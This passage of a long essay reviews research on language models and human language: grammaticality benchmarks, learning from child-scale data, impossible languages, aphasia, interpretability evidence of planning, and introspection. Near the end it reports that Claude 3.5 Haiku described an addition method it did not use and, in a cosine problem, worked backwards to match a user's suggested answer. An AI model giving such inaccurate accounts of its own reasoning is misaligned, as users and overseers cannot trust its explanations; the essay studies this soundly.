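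Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they expected, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, and no probability cut-off reliably separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across different pairs. Critics such as the linguist Evelina Leivada object that people don't need a comparison to see that "Victoria finds these book" is wrong. The objection is fair against using probability as a measure of grammar, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of grammar.

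### How close current models come to people

The standard test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences. People don't get all of them right either. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that, on a sample of the pairs, individuals chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it for 96.4% of pairs.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to pick the better sentence in 348 of these pairs. The models agreed with the human majority on between 93.7% and 95.3% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single person and 93.4% for a panel of five people. By this measure, the models are a better guide to what English speakers accept than a typical English speaker is.

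The models matched people's judgments much less well when people disagreed with BLiMP's intended answers. "James is pleasant to flee from" is supposed to be better than "James is apt to flee from", but the judges were evenly split. In 19 pairs, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. A single person went against the intended answer in 47% of such cases, and the models in only 9% to 20%. The models may have learned the official rules from books about grammar, or even from texts about BLiMP itself.

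The remaining errors also look more alike between models than between models and people. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller open models on the same English pairs and on a set in Quebec French. On pairs where people supported the intended answer but Gemini's ratings did not, the smaller models scored 18.9 percentage points lower than on the other pairs. For example, 92% of Quebec judges preferred a sentence with the French word "copinages" to one with the English borrowing "plugs", but only two of the ten models gave the "copinages" sentence the higher probability.

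White and Arase found that rare words cause some trouble too. They tested seven open base models by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences rather than asking for a choice. The models got 76% to 79% of pairs right with common words and 74% to 78% with very rare ones. They still did well on rules like the one for "this book". The losses were mostly in pairs that depend on a fact about a particular word. For example, "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" is wrong because "toil" has no passive. Another pair depends on the fact that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman. Many English speakers don't know that, so these errors don't clearly separate models from people.

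*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found that models' judgments also correlate with people's on sentences that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. "What did she go out and buy?" sounds fine, while "What did she cough and buy?" sounds odd, even though the structure is the same.

To find out whether a model uses anything like a rule to get these answers, researchers have to look inside it. Millière describes a 2024 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues on a small model choosing between singular and plural verbs. In "The keys that the man lost are here", for example, the verb has to match "keys", although "man" is closer. Fewer than 100 components accounted for much of the model's choice. Early layers detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, and other components carried this information past the clause in between.

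### Learning from as much language as a child hears

Children learn grammar from far less language than the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training text. Estimates collected in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million.

Chomsky argues that what children hear isn't enough to identify the right grammar, so they must be born with some knowledge of what grammars can be like. This is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Its standard example is how to turn a statement into a question:

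- Statement: The man who did read the book will leave.
- Correct question: Will the man who did read the book leave?
- Wrong question: Did the man who read the book will leave?

English speakers form a yes/no question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A child could instead guess that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves. Both rules turn "The man will leave" into "Will the man leave?", so simple sentences don't show which rule is correct. Sentences that do show this make up about 0.2% of the child-scale text that Yang and colleagues collected, and an earlier estimate was below 0.1%. Yet children consistently use the correct rule before they turn five.

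In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the success of these models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". They write grammatical English although nobody built a grammar into them. Millière agrees that this weakens the claim that grammar can't be learned from examples even in principle. But children learn from far fewer words than the 15 trillion used to train some models.

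The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three editions and related studies. The best BLiMP scores were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. The higher score is close to the 88.6% for individual people but well below the 96.4% for their majority judgment, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the fairer comparison.

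Both scores came from GPT-BERT, a model that learns partly by next-token prediction and partly, like BERT, by filling in missing words. A GPT-2 model that learned only by next-token prediction got 75% with 100 million words. So with roughly as much language as a child hears, next-token prediction alone isn't the best way we know for a program to learn grammar. But a method that works well for a neural network may not work well for a child.

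BLiMP mostly covers ordinary grammar, so Yang and colleagues made a harder test from constructions that linguists cite in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a mixture of transcribed speech, stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models got right; guessing would score 50%. The last column is for the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

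| Ungrammatical sentence the model should reject | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

(Each row also includes similar sentences. The original GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because people rarely write it.)

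The small models barely improved on questions when trained on ten times as much text. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every construction, so models can eventually learn the rule, but children learn it from much less text.

The experiment only partly supports Chomsky. Yang and colleagues also removed every sentence they had identified as direct evidence for the correct rules, and this had no consistent effect. Models trained on only 10 million words of the remaining text still scored above chance overall on each of the four constructions, so they must have learned something from indirect evidence. The researchers then tried to help the models learn, for example by training them first on nested brackets or by making them give more weight to recent words. This improved the models' grammar in general, but not consistently on these constructions.

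None of these models learns under the same conditions as a child. BabyLM entrants may go through their text ten times, so 100 million words can amount to a billion words of reading. But children can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak, though blind children learn language too, so sight isn't essential. Millière also warns that a model's failure to learn something from a given amount of text doesn't show that a child would fail.

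### Impossible languages

Chomsky also objects that language models learn too much. He and his co-authors claim that models can learn "impossible" languages, which break the principles that all human languages seem to follow, as easily as real ones. If so, the models can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million words of English or of altered English. In one version, a verb's ending appeared four words after the verb, as in "She walk to the old station S every morning". Human languages don't seem to have grammar rules that count words like this. Other versions reversed or shuffled the words within sentences. The models learned ordinary English best and did worst when the words were in random order.

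Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and on larger models. They measured how much higher the perplexity was than for ordinary English:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% |
| Verb ending four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% |
| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% |

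Reversing English sentences, or shuffling them by a fixed rule, turns each one into exactly one new sentence. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor would therefore do equally well on the original and altered text, so any extra difficulty in these results must come from the way the model learns. Random shuffling, however, makes text less predictable, so the last row is not evidence of a human-like preference.

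Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), object that the difficult languages in such studies are simply more complex or more random, and that Kallini's models learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who were among Kallini's co-authors, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered version was harder. Both claims can be true if some of the differences are very small, as Jia found for reversed English. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini's team did not compare the impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, which is the contrast Chomsky cares about most.

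Later studies gave mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reproduced Kallini's ranking for English with only 10 million words. But when it compared different languages, some real languages were harder to learn than impossible versions of others, according to the summary in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026). *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and its models often did better on the impossible ones.

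Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the changes follow a rule. In their largest model, moving the verb ending raised perplexity by only 1.2%. But the larger models had already learned English before the researchers trained them on the altered text, so their results don't show whether a model could learn an impossible language as its first language.

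Adults can learn such codes too. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. However, brain scans in this line of research suggest that people use different brain areas for impossible rules than for real ones, perhaps because they treat the impossible ones as puzzles.

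Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is therefore wrong for small models that learn English from scratch. But their preference for real languages is fairly weak and doesn't reliably separate human languages from impossible ones.

### Piantadosi and his critics

The linguist Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023). Hu and colleagues quote his argument that the distinction between likely and grammatical sentences is "entirely foreign" to these models. This is true of their raw probabilities, as the example of the moons shows. It is harder to defend for current assistants, which usually answer correctly when asked which sentence is better.

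Katzir's broader complaint, that models are poor theories of how people know and learn language, has held up better. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that people need an inborn grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position in between. They don't think models replace linguistic theories, but they reject the argument that a system trained on strings of words can only represent strings of words. Children learn from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can only represent sounds. In their view, models show that the biases a learner needs could be soft preferences instead of strict grammatical rules, and that many of these preferences could be useful for things besides language.

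In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) go further and expect theories based on such rules to fail as explanations of language in the brain. They point out, for example, that English speakers say "He drove her crazy" or "bananas" but not "He drove her sad", while "made her" goes with almost any adjective. A network can learn which words go together without the concise rule a linguist might look for. Most of the evidence that people learn this way comes from comparing models with brain recordings, a method whose problems Antonello and Huth and others have pointed out.

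The learning experiments are relevant to the parity argument because they show that predicting text can teach a system a great deal of grammar. They don't show that children learn it that way, and the amount of text models need suggests children have some other advantage.

### Thinking without language

Even if people did learn and produce language by prediction, it wouldn't follow that they think by predicting words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "The soup was too hot, so I froze it for a week before lunch"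 is grammatical, so it shows good formal competence, but it shows poor functional competence because freezing soup for a week isn't a sensible way to cool it for lunch.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time were close to people in formal competence and much less consistent in functional competence. That assessment is now dated, because developers have since made models far better at mathematics and programming, partly through post-training. But the distinction between the two kinds of competence rests on evidence about people, much of it from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

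In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. All three had severe trouble with grammar, including sentences such as "The man killed the lion", where only the order of the words shows who killed whom. Yet they could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers also matters, and solve problems with brackets, such as 3 × (4 + 5). In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal found that a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs.

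Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The areas that respond most strongly to sentences respond much less when people do sums or solve logic problems. Piantadosi, with Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson, argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. This is compatible with his view that language models refute Chomsky, because that view is about how people learn language rather than what it is for.

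Varley's patients could still reason, although they could no longer put sentences together or understand them. This is strong evidence against the claim that all human thought is word prediction, since they should then have lost the ability to reason too. The evidence has limits. The men had learned arithmetic before their language was impaired, so language may have been necessary for learning it. They could also still understand and produce some single words. And many people say they talk to themselves while working on a problem, which may help them even if they could manage without it.

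According to predictive coding, people predict something other than words when they think, such as what will happen next. A defender of the claim could adopt this view, but would then have to give up the comparison with next-token prediction in language.

We can't learn from aphasia whether language models can think, either. Brain damage can destroy much of a person's language system and leave reasoning largely intact, so the two must depend on at least partly different areas of the brain. A language model is a single network trained on text, and the cases of Varley's patients don't show that such a network couldn't learn both language and reasoning.

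## Experiments on planning inside language models

An observer could tell the speaker in the café from the device only if something changed, such as the café running out of espresso. Researchers can make similar changes inside a language model, because they can read and alter the numbers it uses to calculate its next-token probabilities.

### Reading a word and changing it

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. To find out what information the list contains, researchers train a probe, a small program that uses the numbers to predict something, such as a word the model will write later. A probe is like the encoding models in the brain studies but works in the opposite direction, from activity to words. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a probe that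 predicted the word after "a" or "an" before the model had written the article. The word the model went on to write was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time.

Decoding a later word is weak evidence that a model plans like the speaker in the café, who already has a drink in mind. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could decode many of its future numbers, although the model has nothing to plan. A model may also hold information about later words because that information helps with the current one, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out. And a probe can decode information that the model never uses.

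Evidence of planning is stronger if changing a model's internal activations changes the text it writes. Researchers can suppress the pattern that seems to represent a word, or add the pattern for a different word. They can also copy in activations from a run on another text, which is called activation patching.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or seeing a board. Probes could decode the whole board from the model's internal numbers. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This shows that the model used a record of the current position, but not that it planned later moves, a distinction that *Before the Choice* (2026) draws.

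Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also shape the words leading up to that word, which they call backward planning. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and suppressing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, because "is" would probably have come next whatever the capital was.

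### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model. They trained a second network to translate much of the model's activity into 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound, and the researchers could trace which features activated which others.

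They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, they traced these steps:

1. At the word "it", features for the rhyming sound became active.
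2. At the line break, those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit". The model had not yet written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like".
4. At the end of the line, the model wrote "rabbit".

The second network imitates Haiku imperfectly, so this was only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by changing Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one changed too, since "like a starving" would not have led to "habit". Haiku's planning therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

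Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" instead of "Whose responses were never flawed".

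The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the method missed some plans or the model sometimes improvised. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. So the experiment shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models do it. (Asking the model would not have settled this, since the same study found that it gives a mistaken account of how it adds numbers.)

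### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested a close variant of the café example on five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the following word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

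When the researchers suppressed the features for "accountant", the probability of "an" fell. In cases where a model had failed, boosting the features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The article depends on a noun these models haven't written yet, so they behave more like the speaker in the café than like the device.

A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this with another test, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1". A model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit. Some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out the number.

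*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The experiments used a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's internal numbers on two kinds of text, such as questions about an eye and questions about a heart. Adding this difference at the question mark pushed the model towards the other answer. When the new answer started with a consonant, all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. The paper calls implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

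The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about small models. Maar and colleagues tested whether pushing a model towards a different noun also changes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models get the article right without help. A small model could have a weak link between the noun and the article that shows up only when someone pushes the model towards a different noun.

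### Where other models keep the rhyme

The studies disagree more about rhymes, where a plan has to last for a whole line. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers counted the model's behavior as planning only if they could find a feature that pointed to a later word. Suppressing that feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output. No feature in Gemma met these criteria. Gemma still produced a rhyme, but its features for "habit" affected the output only when it reached the last word, so it had improvised.

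Maar and colleagues, however, could change the rhyme in all 23 of their models. One couplet began "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and the model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

But in most models, this worked well only when they made the change at the last word of the first line. Even a model that improvises needs that word to find a rhyme, so altering its record of "wing" will change the rhyme whether or not it has a plan. Changing the line break, as in the Haiku experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

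Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two locations by activation patching in 14 open models. In one test, they ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and copied in numbers from a run where the line ended in "fear". In a successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with a word that wasn't in its text. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the numbers in every layer at one token:

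| Model | Change at the last word of line one | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only the largest Gemma used that information there. In that model, five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another, carried most of the effect. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of opening lines, with 20 attempts for each, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large to be sampling error.

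Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen3 suggests how the other models rhyme. A model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending become active and make the model retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. This is closer to looking back at the previous line than to storing a planned word.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line leads towards its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had each model fill in the last word again. All the models chose the original rhyming word (here "trick") more often than chance, even though there was no longer a first line to rhyme with. This suggests backward planning, but a model that doesn't plan ahead could also beat chance by ending its line wherever a rhyming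 word happened to fit.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test and found little backward planning. They steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, which changed both the last word and some of the words before it. With the steering still on, they gave the model the beginning of either the new line or the original one. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the new words didn't seem to make the rhyme more likely. However, the steering may have been strong enough to hide a small effect of those words. The largest models sometimes planned short phrases such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

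Interventions can also mislead if they are made in the wrong place. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the Haiku result held in two small open models. A correction in July explained that the intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. Pushing a model towards "around" just before it writes the rhyming word will make it write "around" whether or not it had a plan.

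Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) then looked for planning at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Adding "around" at the line break in one version of Gemma 2 2B made that the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the lines usually kept their old rhymes, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Replacing the line break's whole internal state with one from a poem with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin describes planning in these models as "not recovered" rather than refuted, since larger models may plan even if small ones don't.

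Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a plan. If storing a rhyming sound is enough, planning is very common. If the model must choose a word before starting the line and write towards it, the evidence is strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku on some poems and much weaker for most of the open models. Planning generally increased with size in these studies, so today's largest models can probably plan more than the studies show. But other factors matter too, since Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, used the line break, while Llama 3, with 70 billion, barely used it.

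### Plans in code and ordinary text

Rhyming is an unusual task, so results from it may not be typical. Nainani and colleagues also applied their criteria to 60 short programming problems that Gemma 2 2B could solve after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest.

One problem was to sort a list of students' marks by the second item in each entry. Python counts from zero, so the program needs the number 1 to pick out that item. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

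The base model solved all 11 of the improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It could plan too, but not always well. In one problem, it had features for both the correct next step in a formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong step led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a planning ability that the base model already has. Next-token training on ordinary text therefore seems to be enough to produce some planning, even though next-token training failed on the bus-map task.

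There is less evidence that models plan far ahead in ordinary writing. Ma and Rui's probes could predict the next few tokens of general text, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing common words. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning, their internal states also contain little information about later steps, except in tasks with a regular pattern. These results don't rule out planning, because a probe can miss information in a form it wasn't built to detect.

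### Counting characters to break a line

Some tasks that sound like pure next-token prediction require elaborate calculations. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. In one example, the Gettysburg Address is split into lines of at most 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would add eight more with its space, making 42, so the correct next token is a line break.

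A person can see when a line is nearly full. A model receives only a sequence of token numbers, so it has to work out the length. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku does it roughly like this:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents the total as a position along a curve, a little like a coiled spring, that twists through six dimensions.
2. It represents the width of the earlier lines along a similar curve.
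3. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two match when the current line is slightly shorter than the full width. Different heads respond at different distances, and together they give the number of characters left.
4. It compares this number with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

The curve leaves more room between neighbouring positions than a straight line would. With 150 positions along a straight line, either neighbours would be too close to tell apart or the numbers would have to become very large. The model can also rotate the curve to compare two lengths.

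The researchers tested whether the model uses the curve by changing its internal numbers. In one text, the current line had reached 42 of 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. They replaced the internal numbers for 42 with the averages for other lengths, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

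Haiku adapted to every line width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. Even much smaller models can learn to break lines, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with open models, notes that size alone doesn't determine how well they do it. The task also involves a very short plan, because the model must have the next word ready before it can tell whether that word fits on the line.

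### Learned statistics and intentions

One could object that all these mechanisms are just learned statistics. Training produced them because they lower the loss on text that people wrote, and people often have the noun in mind when they write "an". *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) similarly suggests that people plan a few words ahead, that this leaves patterns in their sentences, and that models pick up these patterns as a by-product of learning to predict.

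This is probably right about where the mechanisms come from, but it doesn't explain what they do. A table of which words follow which has no entry for "accountant" that someone could suppress to make "an" less likely, and no running total of characters to alter. We can therefore rule out the idea that the models in these experiments only count word sequences when doing these tasks. The mechanisms can still be called statistical, but the word then covers choosing an article to fit a later noun, which people do too.

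The objection is more useful as a warning against generalising from one task to another. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan separately for each task, where planning reduces the loss enough to be worthwhile. The same model may plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but not when writing a couplet, so evidence of planning in one task is only weak evidence of planning in another.

These plans are also much narrower than a speaker's intentions. The speakers in Konopka's experiment prepared a longer description because they had seen two dresses and needed to say which one they meant. Haiku's "rabbit" became active because it rhymed with "grab it" and presumably suited a line about a carrot. Human poets also sometimes choose a rhyme first and then look for something to say that leads to it. But they usually have a reason to write the poem, while Haiku wrote its couplet because the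 researchers asked for one.

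## What speakers, models and developers know about how the words are produced

Ana could explain why she told her friend about a woman giving a man a book, but not how she found the word "gave". Defenders of the parity argument rely on this ignorance when they say that neither speakers nor models can observe how they produce words. Miessler calls both brains and models completely opaque.

That claim combines three separate ones: speakers can't observe how they find their words, language models can't accurately report how they produce theirs, and developers can't fully explain the models they own. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a developer might understand every step of a model that can't report anything about itself.

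### The reasons people give

Most people can give their mother's maiden name immediately but, if asked how they came up with it, can only say that it came to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) take this example from the psychologist George Miller, who wrote that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". They argue that people are also unaware of the process behind their judgments and choices, even though they usually have an explanation ready.

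In one experiment on how a word comes to mind, they had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled how often students gave the target word (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

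When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But their answers were barely related to the actual effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number the pair had probably influenced.

In another study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

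Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their answers by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the process that produced the answers. On this account, people are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one.

They cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that fits this explanation well. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

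These studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended some uses of verbal reports, as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's article was cited more than it was followed up, and Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, found no research programme continuing its work.

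The detergent experiment gives the parity argument some support, because word pairs the students had seen earlier made them more likely to say "Tide" without noticing the influence. But the pairs changed only about one answer in ten, and every student who said "Tide" was also trying to name a detergent.

People know even less about how they apply grammar. Most English speakers would say "a big red balloon" rather than "a red big balloon", but few could state the rule, so linguists usually ask people whether a sentence sounds right instead of asking for the rule. Such judgments can reveal rules that people know only implicitly, as Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

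### Hearing oneself say a different word

People may not always know which word they have just said, either. Lind, Hall and colleagues tested this at Lund University by asking people to name the colour of the letters in a printed word (*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, 2014). If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey".

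The 78 participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked out most other sound. Four times in 250 words, the equipment replaced what they were saying with an earlier recording of their own voice, so that they said "grey" but heard "green", or the reverse. (The Swedish words, *grå* and *grön*, start with the same two sounds.) The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

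When the recording started within 20 milliseconds of the real word, participants noticed 32% of the swaps, and most of those who noticed had only a vague suspicion. They accepted the recorded word as their own in 85% of the swaps they didn't notice. Some answered that they had said "green", and others corrected themselves with remarks such as "I mean grey".

Lind and colleagues concluded that speakers partly work out what they have said by listening to themselves. A companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), calls this the "self-comprehension" hypothesis. The hypothesis challenges Levelt's account, in which the speaker has a clear message before speaking and can check the words against it.

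Critics recalculated the detection rate as 73%. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, reply that this figure includes swaps made after a participant had already caught one and was listening for more. The rate for each person's first swap alone is 38%, even though half of those swaps were badly timed. This is probably the fairest figure, since it doesn't depend on which later trials the researchers left out.

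The critics also argued that naming colours in this task takes so much attention that people have little left for checking their speech. Lind and colleagues think the task made checking easier than in conversation, because the right answer had just been on the screen and participants rarely made mistakes. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, and it tested only one pair of similar-sounding words.

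It also shows less about how well speakers know their intentions than about how well they know which words they said. A participant who says "I mean grey" is wrong about which word they said, but knows which one they wanted to say.

### What models report about themselves

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, they found two calculations running side by side:

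1. One estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and arrived at a total near 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no sign that Haiku had carried a 1. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but learned to add separately, through whatever reduced its errors in training.

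Haiku's answer, like the students' explanations for "Tide", gave a plausible general account instead of the actual cause. But when people say they carried the 1, they often really did.

Haiku's written working could be misleading too. In one problem, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and multiply the result by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

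A single arithmetic problem can't show how accurately models report on themselves in general. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models using the probabilities that models give to sentences, which can be measured exactly. For each pair of sentences, they compared the probabilities and also asked the model which sentence was better. The models did well by both methods, but that could be because both depend on English grammar. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a near-copy, such as the same kind of model trained from different random starting weights.

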